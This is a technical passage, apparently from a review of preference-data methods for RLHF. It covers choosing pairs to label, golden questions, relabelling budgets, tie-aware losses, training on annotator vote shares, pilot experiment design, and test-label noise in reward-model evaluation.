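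*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reached the opposite conclusion. The researchers collected responses from 30 models, predicted each response's quality and the uncertainty of that prediction, and tested several ways of choosing one pair per prompt. The table gives the improvement over the starting model, on four benchmarks for fine-tuned models and on RewardBench 2 for reward models.

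| Pair chosen for labelling | Fine-tuned model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Most uncertain comparison | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Two responses that may be the best | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| A large model's answer against a small one's, with no label | 0.137 | 0.100 |

Fine-tuning on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs with large predicted gaps produced better models than fine-tuning on 60,000 random pairs. Reward models needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match those trained on a complete dataset chosen without this method.

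In the last row, the researchers got their best fine-tuning result by assuming that the large model's answer was better, without asking a judge. When the gap is that wide, a person paid to label the pair will usually confirm that assumption. Large-gap pairs can make good training data, but an AI judge can label most of them. The reward-model result shows the limit of this shortcut, because always comparing the same two models gave much less varied data.

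The two teams also meant different things by "small margin". In Yang's experiment, the predicted winner was correct for only 54–55% of small-margin pairs and 61–63% of large-margin pairs. The margins were therefore a poor guide to quality, and many small-margin pairs may have had a real difference that the model had not learned. A reward model also replaced the human annotators. It labelled even the closest pairs consistently, whereas people would have judged them slowly and often disagreed.

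*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found little benefit from choosing which pairs to label. The method selected the prompts on which a model was least certain, then the pairs with the largest margins. Across four models of up to 7 billion parameters, this did not consistently raise win rates above random selection, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. Selection did prevent some training runs from collapsing. On harmlessness data, one small model lost an average of 9.6 points on general benchmarks with random pairs but almost nothing with selected ones. The study tested only one selection method, with AI labels.

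Evidence from real annotators is scarce. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) describes tests of methods for selecting comparisons on simulated control tasks, such as moving through a maze. Selection often helped when the labels were artificial and error-free, but none of the methods did better than choosing at random when the labels came from crowd workers. These tasks differ from judging text, but the result is a reason to compare any selection method with a random sample before relying on it.

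Spending more effort on each pair may be safer than searching for the most informative one. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) recommends comparing against the best of several responses when human labels are the bottleneck, and producing more pairs with fewer candidates when AI judges do the labelling. Finding the best of N responses in a knockout tournament takes N − 1 comparisons, not the paper's figure of about log₂N, which is the number of rounds. For eight responses, a person would make seven comparisons, costing $140 at $20 per judgement, so a team would need a cheap model to do most of the selection.

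The best method for ranking many responses to the same prompt depends on the labelling budget. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) found that choosing comparisons for their expected information, in a format based on Swiss tournaments, worked best with few judgements. A method that ranks responses by their overall records did better when judgements were almost unlimited.

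### Catching careless work with golden questions

A golden question is a pair with a known answer, placed among ordinary pairs to check whether an annotator is paying attention. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) gives two requirements for these questions. The answer must be clear, because a wrong answer to a near-tie is not evidence of carelessness. The question must also look like the others, or annotators will concentrate only when they recognize a test.

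They suggest using a few tens to a hundred such questions. A reward model can select the pairs on which it is most confident as candidates, and experts can then remove any doubtful ones. On most of six human preference datasets, a reward model agreed with the human label for over 90% of the tenth of pairs on which it was most confident.

Liu, Cai and colleagues compared these questions with obvious checks, such as "Please select the first option", in a test with 90 crowd workers. They measured each worker's accuracy on the other pairs. The gap between workers who passed every check and those who failed at least one was larger with the realistic questions, so these identified careful workers better. The experiment did not establish how much better people work when they know such questions are present.

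The pass mark needs to allow for occasional mistakes. Suppose an inattentive annotator reads 70% of pairs carefully and guesses on the rest, which gives an error rate of 15% on clear questions, while a careful annotator gets 1% of them wrong.

| Rule for 20 golden questions | Careful annotator passes | Inattentive annotator passes |
|---|---|---|
| No mistakes | 82% | 4% |
| At most one mistake | 98% | 18% |

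The researchers propose paying annotators a base amount plus a bonus for passing a test made up of golden questions. Longer tests are more reliable, but they also let annotators predict the outcome, so some will reduce their effort until they are only just likely to pass. In the theoretical model, the variance of the pass-or-fail result therefore shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of golden questions. Increasing n from 25 to 100 reduces the variance by somewhat more than half. If annotators' effort were fixed, the variance would shrink exponentially.

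An annotator who reads carefully but never checks facts will pass every easy golden question. A team should therefore include some harder pairs with expert-verified answers, such as a fluent response with a false claim next to a plain correct one. Selecting golden questions only by a reward model's confidence would miss such pairs and could penalize annotators who correctly disagree with the model.

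### Spending a fixed relabelling budget

Once an audit has estimated the share of wrong labels in each group of pairs, the effective-pairs formula can show where a new judgement helps most. If a fraction p of a group's labels are wrong, each pair is worth (1 − 2p)² with the best weighting, which includes flipping when p is above 50%. A new label with error rate g is worth (1 − 2g)². The gain from relabelling one pair is therefore

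(1 − 2g)² − (1 − 2p)².

| Group | Old labels wrong | New labels wrong | Gain per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly negative margin | 84% | 5% | 0.35 |
| Mildly negative margin, clear difference | 55% | 10% | 0.63 |
| Near-tie | 50% | 45% | 0.01 |
| Unflagged | 11% | 5% | 0.20 |

These illustrative rates support RLTHF's approach of flipping the most contradicted pairs and sending the next group to people. They also show that low confidence alone is a poor reason to pay for a new label, because both old and new labels on near-ties are almost useless.

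A team with a fixed budget could proceed as follows:

1. Audit the flagged pairs by margin and subject, and estimate the reviewers' error rate in each group.
2. Flip any group whose labels are mostly wrong, if the audit is clear enough, and set near-ties aside.
3. Reserve about a tenth of the judgements for golden questions and for a random sample of unflagged pairs, which may contain mistakes the filter cannot see.
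4. Divide each group's gain by the price of a judgement and start with the highest result.
5. Buy one judgement per pair, under the same blind conditions as the audit, and give reviewers guidance and tools.
6. After spending about half the budget, retrain the reward model, score the pairs again and choose the second batch.

Liu and colleagues chose the next batch differently, and a team could add their method at step 6. They tested their current reward model on human-verified pairs, then retrieved unverified pairs similar to those it had judged. They retrieved up to eight for each mistake and fewer for each correct prediction, depending on the model's confidence. They sent these pairs to AI judges, but a team could send them to people. Because this search starts from verified mistakes, it can find confident errors that a search for negative margins would miss.

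It is usually best to start with one judgement per pair. In the group with mildly negative margins, a single judgement adds 0.63 effective pairs. Buying two judgements for every pair, and a third only when they disagree, takes 2.18 judgements per pair on average and reduces the error rate from 10% to 2.8%, but adds only 0.40 effective pairs per judgement. The judgements after the first add about 0.21 each, roughly as much as relabelling an unflagged pair, so the team can leave them until every pair in the better groups has one judgement.

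When the team pays for a second review of new labels, it should start with the least certain ones. If 40% of a group's old labels are wrong and reviewers err 10% of the time, a new label is wrong about 7% of the time when it agrees with the old one and about 14% of the time when it disagrees. In that group, the second reviewer should check the disagreements first.

A team with $20,000 can buy 1,000 judgements at $20 each. After reserving 100, it could relabel 900 mildly contradicted pairs and gain about 570 effective pairs. If it gave each pair two or three judgements, it could relabel only about 410 pairs and would gain about 360. Buying 900 new pairs from the original annotators at the same price would add about 500 in the earlier example with 80% flag precision. Relabelling has a modest advantage, which disappears if the careful reviewers can label new pairs just as accurately.

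The team can use the share of old labels that reviewers overturn to decide when to stop relabelling. If old and new labels have the same error rate g, reviewers will still overturn 2g(1 − g) of the old ones, which is 18% when g is 10%. Once the rate in a batch falls to that level, further relabelling introduces as many mistakes as it fixes. The team should also stop when relabelling the next group would gain less per dollar than collecting a new pair, even if money remains.

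Benchmark scores are a slower signal of when to stop. Liu and colleagues suggest stopping when another million curated pairs raises the score by less than a chosen amount, such as 0.3 points. The effect of a few hundred relabelled pairs may be too small to distinguish from the variation between training runs, so a team with a small budget will learn more from the overturn rate.

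## Reusing ties, disputed pairs and outdated pairs

Judging a near-tie again adds almost no information, and a new judgement cannot settle a difference in taste or improve two poor responses. To get some value from such pairs, a team has to record the judgement differently, rewrite a response, or keep only the parts that are still useful.

### Dropping ties or learning from them

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes how NVIDIA prepared HelpSteer3 for a later reward model. Each pair had a score from −3 to 3, and the developers dropped every pair that scored 0, leaving 36,000 of 40,000. Each pair had at least three judgements, so they discarded at least 12,000 judgements, worth $8,400 at $0.70 each or $240,000 at $20. The annotators' scale had no midpoint, so a 0 meant that votes for the two sides had roughly cancelled out. The dropped pairs therefore probably included disputes as well as near-ties.

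The alternative is a loss that treats a tie as a third possible outcome. In a model that the statistician Roger Davidson proposed in 1970, if A scores m higher than B, then

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m) + 2ν e^(−m/2)),

P(tie) = 2ν e^(−m/2) × P(A wins).

The constant ν sets how common ties are. At ν = 1, equally good responses tie half the time.

| Margin | A wins | Tie | B wins |
|---|---|---|---|
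| 0 | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | 53% | 39% | 7% |
| 4 | 78% | 21% | 1% |

The loss is the negative log probability of the recorded outcome. A tie has no effect on a model that already scores the two responses equally. If the scores differ, training on the tie reduces the margin between them. The gradient of the loss with respect to the margin is 0.23 at a margin of 2 and 0.38 at a margin of 4.

Under this model, wins still outnumber losses by a factor of e^m, so dropping ties does not bias the scores, though it can lose information. The loss is zero when the responses are equally good, about a third at a true margin of 2, and almost three quarters at 4, because ties are most informative when one response should have won easily.

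Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, tested this approach on translation and summarization. For translation, they generated 32 translations of each sentence and scored them automatically. The best and worst made a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores made a tied pair. Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the slightly better output as the winner, made the trained models worse. When they added the tied pairs using Davidson's model, or a similar one by Rao and Kupper, the trained models performed about as well as those trained on clear pairs alone and stayed closer to the starting model.

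Training on ties also made the models less overconfident. Models trained with DPO on clear pairs alone usually gave one side of a new tied pair a probability close to 100%. In one test, DPO's margins correctly identified 33% of ties and 87% of clear pairs, compared with 72% and 75% for the Rao–Kupper version.

Datasets with graded preferences allow a finer version. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, divide the range of margins into bands, such as "about equal", "slightly better" and "better", and learn the boundaries from the data. If the "about equal" band runs from −t to t, its probability is

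σ(t − m) − σ(−t − m).

This is the Rao–Kupper formula for a tie. Chen and colleagues fixed t at 1.1, but Afsharrad and colleagues learned it. They trained three language models on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 and scored them on two benchmarks. Their best version beat three simpler ways of using graded labels in seven of the twelve comparisons. They did not measure how much the "about equal" pairs contributed.

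Results on ties outside language models are mixed. *Reward Lightning* (2026), which presents a video generation method, found that an ordinary Bradley–Terry loss often gave tied videos substantially different scores, while a tie-aware loss kept their scores nearly equal. But *RENEW* (2026), which trains models to predict how puzzles and mazes change, reports only small and inconsistent differences between dropping ties and recording them as 50% preferences.

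PLC-DPO can treat a pair as correct, reversed or tied. When Cho and colleagues replaced up to 30% of UltraFeedback's pairs with pairs whose responses had equal scores, PLC-DPO's lead over DPO trained on the same data grew from 8.3 to 18.5 points. However, a model trained on the original data gave these tied pairs an average tie weight of 0.094, only slightly above the 0.084 for ordinary pairs. The flip weight differed more, at 0.194 for tied pairs and 0.127 for ordinary ones. Removing the tie state had also lowered performance by only 1.4 points in the earlier test. Reducing tied pairs' influence on training clearly helps, but the evidence that they need a separate category is weak.

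A slight preference can also serve as a yardstick for a stronger one. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, show a labeller two preference pairs and ask which preference is stronger. Training then uses the loss

−log σ(m_strong − m_weak),

where the weaker pair's margin counts as a fixed number. The weaker pair sets a minimum for the stronger one, but its own label never pushes the model. With comparisons derived from UltraFeedback's AI scores, one version ranked test pairs correctly about eight percentage points more often than the nearest alternative. When an AI model made the comparisons, only the quality of generated answers improved. The method suits slight preferences better than exact ties, because a weaker margin of zero turns the formula back into the ordinary loss.

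### Why annotators disagree

Disputed pairs need a different treatment, which depends on why the annotators disagreed. Zhang and colleagues studied diverging preferences and found that annotators strongly preferred opposite responses in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs. The causes they list suggest several repairs.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|---|
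| Length | 38% | 44% | Store the share of votes, or state the desired length in the prompt |
| Format, such as lists or paragraphs | 20% | 32% | The same, for format |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% | Store the share of votes |
| Technical depth | 10% | 10% | State the reader's background in the prompt |
| Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% | Add the missing detail and judge again |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% | Decide on a policy and add it to the guidelines |
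| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% | Have someone check the facts |

Annotators can disagree about a pair for several reasons. MultiPref has many disputes over refusals, probably because it includes prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data. For those pairs, deciding which response to prefer is better than using the share of votes, since a developer usually wants a consistent policy on what to refuse.

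An AI judge will not reliably show which pairs people disagree about. On MultiPref, the judge Zhang and colleagues tested picked a winner for 73.8% of disputed pairs and 73.1% of pairs people agreed on. When one response to a harmful prompt complied and the other refused, the judge chose the compliant response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. Relabelling disputed pairs with such a judge would replace a real division of opinion with the judge's preference.

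*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of annotator disagreement, separates systematic variation, which a model can learn, from random variation. Both can produce the same votes. Suppose everyone would prefer A on reflection, but each annotator errs 16% of the time. Five annotators will split 3–2 for A on 15% of such pairs. The majority label is then correct, and a 60% preference for A would understate how much better it is.

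### Training on the share of votes

If the split reflects real differences, a team can train on the share of votes, q, instead of the majority label. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) suggests averaging annotators' votes to obtain q, and *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) uses the corresponding DPO loss:

L = −q log σ(m) − (1 − q) log σ(−m).

The push toward A is q − σ(m), where q is the share of annotators who preferred A and σ(m) is the share the model predicts. If annotators split 3–2 in favor of A, q is 0.6, and the push reaches zero when the model also predicts 0.6.

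| Treatment of a 3–2 split | Push toward A at margin 0 | Push at margin 2 | Where the push stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 0.50 | 0.12 | Never |
| Share of votes | 0.10 | −0.28 | Margin of 0.41 |
| Recorded as an even tie | 0 | −0.38 | Margin of 0 |
| Discarded | 0 | 0 | – |

If only the majority label is kept, the model learns from a 3–2 split exactly as it would from a unanimous vote. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* requires at least 70% agreement, so it would discard a pair split 3–2. On close pairs, keeping only the majority of five votes loses about 30% of the information in the votes.

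Five votes give only a rough estimate of the true share. The 95% interval for a 3–2 split runs from 23% to 88%, so the target for any single pair may be far off, though the errors tend to average out over many similar pairs. If some pairs have five votes and others two, the team should also multiply each pair's loss by its number of votes, provided the annotators judged independently.

In *Same Target, Different Basins*, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) compared these kinds of label on images that many people had classified. Models trained on vote shares predicted the spread of human answers much better than those trained on majority labels (average loss of 0.51 against 0.73). They also named the most popular class slightly more accurately (86.9% against 85.7%). When each image had only five votes, training on one vote per image and changing that vote between passes worked slightly better than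 training on the share. This is less practical for reward models, which often train for a single pass, as NVIDIA's developers did to get their best results for *Nemotron-Cascade*.

For preference data, the benefit is less certain. When Zhang and colleagues trained a Bradley–Terry model on every MultiPref vote instead of the majority label, the average probability it gave the chosen response fell from 79% to 67% on pairs where people agreed. Its margins were no better than the majority-label model's at distinguishing disputed pairs from agreed ones, and both models did slightly worse than guessing at this task.

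An ordinary model gives each response a single score, so a small margin between two responses can mean either a near-tie or a dispute. Zhang and colleagues' model instead predicts an average score and a spread for each response. They counted a difference below 0.5 as a tie and one above 1.5 as a strong preference. If the average difference is zero and its standard deviation is 0.5, the model predicts 68% ties and almost no strong preferences. With a standard deviation of 2, it predicts 20% ties and 45% strong preferences, split equally between the two responses. This model ranked responses about as accurately as the ordinary one. It scored 0.62 at identifying disputes on MultiPref, where guessing scores 0.5 and the ordinary model scored 0.46.

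Another solution is to train several reward models that disagree in the same proportions as people. If people split 3–2 in favor of response A, models with 60% of the total weight would prefer A. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) calls such a set pairwise calibrated and proves that the number of models needed is at most proportional to 1/ε, where ε is the average squared error in the predicted shares. The developer cannot tell from vote shares which people hold which views, so the models need not correspond to real groups. The developer also has to train a language model for each reward model and decide which one answers a given user.

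Two results favour removing or settling disputes. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues put back samples whose helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points, and the reward model's RewardBench score fell from 93.7 to 92.7. The drop is small, and RewardBench does not test whether a model predicts when raters will disagree. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared yes-or-no labels for solution steps with estimated probabilities that each step was correct. After filtering, the yes-or-no labels worked substantially better. The probabilities came from repeated model attempts rather than human votes, but because a mathematical step is either right or wrong, a split vote on one is a reason to check it.

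### Rewriting one response

When both responses are poor or nearly identical, a team can edit one of them to create a clear difference. In the running-routine pair, an annotator could replace "Sure, what kind of program are you looking for?" with a beginner's plan of three short runs a week. The edited response should be better than both originals, so one edit creates two new pairs with known labels. Meta used this approach for Llama 3 in 2024. Annotators improved some of the preferred responses, and each edited version ranked above both originals. In contrastive revision, also from 2024, a stronger AI model makes small corrections to a response. The corrected version becomes the chosen response and the original the rejected one.

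*Nemotron-Cascade* instead made one response worse. A model rewrote each prompt to be slightly off-topic, and a strong model answered the altered prompt. That answer became the rejected response to the original prompt, and a good answer from a weaker model became the chosen one. The rejected response was fluent but missed the point, which made the pair harder than an obviously bad answer would have. *Nemotron-Cascade* also tried asking strong models to answer the original prompts with subtle errors, but this failed. The paper does not report how much the generated pairs improved the reward model.

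Whether an edit is cheaper than a new comparison depends on how long the edit takes. Suppose a comparison takes a specialist seven minutes and has a 16% chance of being wrong, which makes it worth 0.46 effective pairs. If an edit has only a 5% chance of failing to improve the response, each resulting pair is worth 0.81, or 1.75 comparisons. An edit that yields one useful pair therefore costs less per effective pair if it takes under about 12 minutes. At $170 an hour, that limit is $35, compared with $20 for the comparison. An edit that improves on both originals yields two pairs, so the limit could approach 25 minutes, but the pairs share a response and partly repeat each other.

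An AI model can make the edit cheaply, but having a specialist check the result brings the total cost back to about that of a comparison. Edits can also bias the reward model. If every edit adds detail, the model may learn to prefer longer responses, so some edits should shorten the response instead.

### Comparisons of an older model's responses

A pair can lose value with age even if its label is still correct. Suppose an older model made a factual error in 30% of its responses and the current one does so in 2%. Exactly one response would contain an error in 42% of the old pairs, but in only 4% of new ones. Much of the training signal in the old pairs would therefore be about avoiding a mistake that the current model rarely makes. The old pairs would be less useful for training it to choose between two accurate answers.

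With DPO, old pairs can also make the current model worse, because training favours responses poorer than the model's own. Cho and colleagues observed this when they trained newer models on HH-RLHF, whose responses date from 2022 or earlier. Every method they tested eventually lowered performance. PLC-DPO declined later than the others and was the only method whose best checkpoint scored above the starting model on prompts like those in the dataset. The researchers did not run the same test with fresh comparisons, so the result does not show how much replacing the old pairs would help.

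Old comparisons can be more useful for training a reward model, which then scores the current model's own answers. For *Nemotron-Cascade*, NVIDIA trained a reward model on HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and the generated pairs, took prompts from the same data, and had the language model write eight new answers to each. The language model's scores rose on nearly every benchmark. Prompts unlike those in the reward model's training data often made training unstable or caused it to collapse, so the old prompts were useful as well as the comparisons. Mathematics prompts were an exception, because the reward model scored those answers less reliably than an automatic check. Including them lowered the score on a competition mathematics test by 2%.

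*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reuses HelpSteer3 in a similar way. Its reward model writes an analysis of two responses before scoring them, and it compares every pair of new answers to a prompt. The annotation guidelines can also be reused. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang and colleagues put them in the prompt of this kind of reward model, which they trained to predict human rankings.

| Part of an old pair | Remaining use | When it stops being useful |
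|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Generating new answers to compare | Users no longer ask for such things |
| Guidelines | Instructing annotators and AI judges | The developer's policy has changed |
| Chosen response | A good example, or a rejected response to a better new answer | As a good example, once the current model usually does better |
| Rejected response | An example of a fault to avoid | The current model no longer makes that mistake |
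| Label | Training a reward model | It depends on a fault that has become rare |

A team can check how outdated its data is by having the current model answer the old prompts and an AI judge compare each new answer with the stored chosen response. At about a cent per comparison, checking 10,000 prompts costs about $100. If the stored response wins, the old pair can stay in DPO training. If the new answer clearly wins, it can become the chosen response and the stored one the rejected response, though someone should check a sample for bias in the judge. If the result is close, the team needs a new human judgement at full price.

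## Testing the choice at equal cost

The effective-pairs formula and published experiments suggest which treatment should suit a set of flagged pairs, but the best choice depends on a team's own filter, reviewers and prices. A team can compare the treatments in a pilot. For a fair comparison, each treatment must start with the same pairs and budget, and the test set must be built without using the filter.

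### Six arms from one pool

Suppose a team has 10,000 expert pairs that cost $20 each, and its filter flags a fifth of them. The team draws 2,500 pairs at random for the pilot, about 500 of them flagged. Each arm, or version of the dataset, starts from the same pairs and flags.

| Arm | Treatment of the 500 flagged pairs | What the money buys | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | Unchanged | 50 new pairs | $1,000 |
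| Discard | Dropped | 50 new pairs | $1,000 |
| Flip | Labels reversed | A share of the audit | $1,000 |
| Reweight | Weight set from the audit | A share of the audit | $1,000 |
| Relabel | A careful reviewer judges each pair again | 500 judgements | $10,000 |
| Buy new pairs | The best of the first four treatments | 500 new pairs, or 450 if the treatment needs the audit | $10,000 |

The team first runs the four arms that cost $1,000 each. Flipping and reweighting depend on an audit of flag precision, which costs $4,000 if one specialist checks 200 pairs. The pilot covers a quarter of the dataset, so the team charges each of these two arms a quarter of that cost, or $1,000. Keeping and discarding need no audit, so the team spends the $1,000 for each of those arms on new pairs.

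The team then compares the two $10,000 arms. The same reviewers should label both the old pairs and the new ones, or the result will partly reflect differences between reviewers. Little of this money is wasted, because the team can use both sets of labels in its final training data.

Each arm's budget should also include the cost of filtering and training. An AI judge that sees all 2,500 pairs in both orders costs $50. Djuhera's team needed about 88 GPU-hours to train on 270,000 pairs, so at an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, a run on 2,500 pairs costs less than $3. These costs hardly matter when each label costs $20, but if labels cost a cent each, a filter that requires eight extra training runs would cost nearly as much as the whole pilot set.

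### What to hold fixed

The closest published template for the $1,000 arms is PrefCleanBench. Yeh and Li (2025) used it in *Clean First, Align Later* to compare 13 cleaning methods on four datasets. For several methods, they trained one model after discarding the flagged pairs and another after flipping them. The results below are for Llama3-8B trained with DPO, with a filter that flags a pair when most of six public reward models disagree with its label. A separate reward model scored the answers.

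| Dataset | No cleaning | Discard | Flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Across five ways of flagging pairs, discarding scored higher than flipping in 16 of 20 comparisons. Discarding beat no cleaning in 13 of the 20, while flipping did so in only three. Yeh and Li read 50 of the flagged HelpSteer2 pairs and found that many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a vague question, and some had correct labels, so flipping could not repair either kind of pair.

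Their training procedure may have made flipping look worse than it is. Before DPO, they trained each model to imitate the chosen responses in its own version of the data, so the model trained on the flipped version learned to imitate responses that annotators had rejected. In a pilot, the team should do this step once and start every arm from the resulting model.

If every arm makes one pass through its data, the discard arm trains for a fifth fewer steps than the keep arm. A second discard run with as many steps as the keep arm would show whether that difference matters. A run that discards 500 random pairs would be another useful control.

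The team should give each arm the same number of tuning attempts and judge those attempts on data outside the final test. For some methods, Yeh and Li tried removing or flipping 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the pairs and reported the best result. Their win rates came from 200 prompts, which gives a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. If all four settings were equally good and their errors independent, the highest measured win rate would still be about 3.6 points above the true one.

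### How many seeds to run

A seed fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the order of the data. To have about an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d between two arms, a team needs roughly

n = 16s²/d²

runs per arm, where s is the standard deviation between runs. If s is 0.5 points and a one-point difference matters, four runs are enough. If s is 1 point, the team needs 16. Five runs of the keep arm give a first estimate of s.

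One result from PrefCleanBench shows why single runs are risky. On PKU-SafeRLHF, discarding the pairs that all six reward models rejected lowered the score from 6.32 to 3.27, but discarding every pair that a majority rejected, including those same pairs, raised it from 6.32 to 8.48. Better labels alone can hardly explain both results, so some of the difference may be chance. Liu and colleagues at Skywork warn that their 0.1-point gain from AI curation may also be within the randomness of training.

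Changing the seed doesn't show how much the result depends on which pairs are in the pilot. The team can also train each run on a different random 80% of the pilot pairs, using the same subset in every arm.

### How wrong test labels distort accuracy

If 20% of test labels are wrong at random, a perfect reward model scores 80%, because it disagrees with every wrong label. In general, if a model is right on a share a of pairs and a share t of test labels are wrong, its measured accuracy is

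a(1 − t) + (1 − a)t = t + (1 − 2t)a.

At t = 20%, a model that is right 75% of the time scores 65%, and one that is right 80% of the time scores 68%, so the difference between them shrinks from five points to three. Detecting the smaller difference takes about 1/(1 − 2t)² = 2.8 times as many test pairs. Noise reduces the effective number of training pairs by the same factor.

Random errors leave the ranking of the two models unchanged, but systematic errors can reverse it. For example, if 200 of 1,000 test labels wrongly favour the longer response, and only Model A has learned this bias from the training data, Model A can score higher than Model B even when Model B is more accurate.

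| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the 800 correct labels | 720 | 720 |
| Agrees with the 200 wrong labels | 150 | 20 |
| Measured accuracy | 87% | 74% |
| True accuracy | 77% | 90% |

Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues (2021), in *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints*, produced such a reversal with image classifiers. They made 40% of the training and test labels wrong, with errors that depended on the image. The classifier that scored higher on the noisy test labels, 46.5% to 45.9%, scored lower on correct labels, 65.8% to 69.9%. Relabelling a selected 10% of the test set brought the two about level, and relabelling 20% put the better one ahead by 0.6 points. When the errors were unrelated to the image, the better classifier stayed ahead on the noisy labels. They advise cleaning test labels to an acceptable level before spending anything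 on training labels.

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) reports a similar pattern in real test sets. On mislabelled examples, larger models matched the original wrong labels more often than smaller models did, and the corrected labels less often.

For the pilot, careful reviewers should label a random sample drawn before filtering, and no arm should train on it. The team can use the 400 pairs from a full audit if it weights flagged and unflagged pairs by their shares of the dataset. If one model is right and the other wrong on 15% of pairs, this test can reliably separate them only when their accuracies differ by about 4.5 percentage points or more. A thousand new test pairs with three expert judgements each would cost $60,000, so the test set can cost a team with expert data more than the repair.

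To estimate the remaining error rate, reviewers can judge some test pairs again weeks later. Their answers may vary, since people in one dataset that Ghafouri and colleagues analysed rated identical content across the whole scale. If reviewers agree with their earlier answers 90% of the time, their random error rate is about 5%. Repeating the question cannot reveal mistakes that they make consistently.

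### When the filter also cleans the test set

Running the filter on the test set as well can make the less accurate model score higher. Suppose all 1,000 test labels are correct, but the filter is biased against short answers and flags 100 pairs in which the short answer is better. The keep model is right on 828 of the 900 unflagged pairs and 70 of the flagged ones, or 898 in total. The discard model, trained without such pairs, is right on 846 and 30, or 876 in total.

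| Test set | Keep | Discard |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 correct labels | 89.8% | 87.6% |
| Flagged pairs removed | 92.0% | 94.0% |
| Flagged labels flipped | 85.8% | 91.6% |

The discard model is worse, but it scores higher on both versions of the test set that the filter changed. Published tests have had related problems. Wang and colleagues tested their reward models partly on pairs where GPT-4 agreed with the annotators, and Xu's team measured RLTHF against labels the team had already flipped to fit a reward model. Filtering can also make a test unfair by making it harder, a risk named in the title of *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021).

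An AI judge can cause the same problem without changing the test set. In one PrefCleanBench method, GPT-4o chose which labels to flip, and the same version of GPT-4o then judged the trained models. The models won or tied 51.5% to 62.5% of comparisons across the four datasets, but their scores from the separate reward model fell on all four. Part of this gap may come from counting ties as successes, since two equally good models would then both score above 50%. Cho and colleagues avoided that problem by counting a tie as half a win, and they also randomized the order of the answers.

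A different judge may not be independent, because models from the same family can share preferences. *Preference Leakage* (2025) examines this contamination between the models that generate training data and those that judge the results. It finds the problem in many settings and reports that AI judges have difficulty detecting it.

### Why reward-model accuracy is not enough

Even with correct test labels, a more accurate reward model may not train a better language model. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* by training ten reward models on one dataset with different shares of labels flipped. They treated each model in turn as the truth, used the others to improve a language model, and measured how much of the improvement available from the "true" model each of the others achieved.

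Accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with this result in best-of-n, where the reward model only picks the best of several answers. The correlation was 0.61 when the language model was trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Reward models with similar accuracy could still give quite different results.

Studies from 2026 found weaker relationships.

| Study | Reward models compared | Correlation between accuracy and result |
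|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Ten, differing in flipped labels | 0.75 with best-of-n, 0.61 with PPO |
| Shang and colleagues | 13 existing models | Below 0.4, sometimes negative |
| Lai and colleagues | A few that explain their verdicts | 0.22 to 0.38 |
| *Personalized RewardBench* | Ranked on three benchmarks | 0.09 to 0.26 with best-of-n, 0.03 to 0.37 with PPO |

The correlations for *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) are all multiples of 1/35, as they would be for a ranking of six models. With so few models, even 0.37 could be due to chance. In *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026), accuracy on one benchmark ranged only from about 73% to 76%, which makes a strong correlation unlikely. But *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) deliberately used models with a wide range of scores and averaged three runs for each of four language models, so a narrow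 range cannot explain all the weak results. The 2024 experiment is the most like a pilot, because its reward models differed only in their labels. A large gap in accuracy between two arms is therefore useful evidence, but a gap of one or two points is not.

Shang and colleagues explain that reinforcement learning mainly raises the probability of answers that the language model already produces and that score above its average. A reward model that confuses two answers below that average therefore does little harm. Some errors help. In one simulation, the best answer earned a reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and the rest −1. The model first settled on the mediocre answer and stalled. When the researchers wrongly gave that answer −1, the model learned the best answer without stalling. They also tested a version of accuracy that ignores a misranking when the worse answer scores below average.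 It usually predicted results better than ordinary accuracy, though still weakly.

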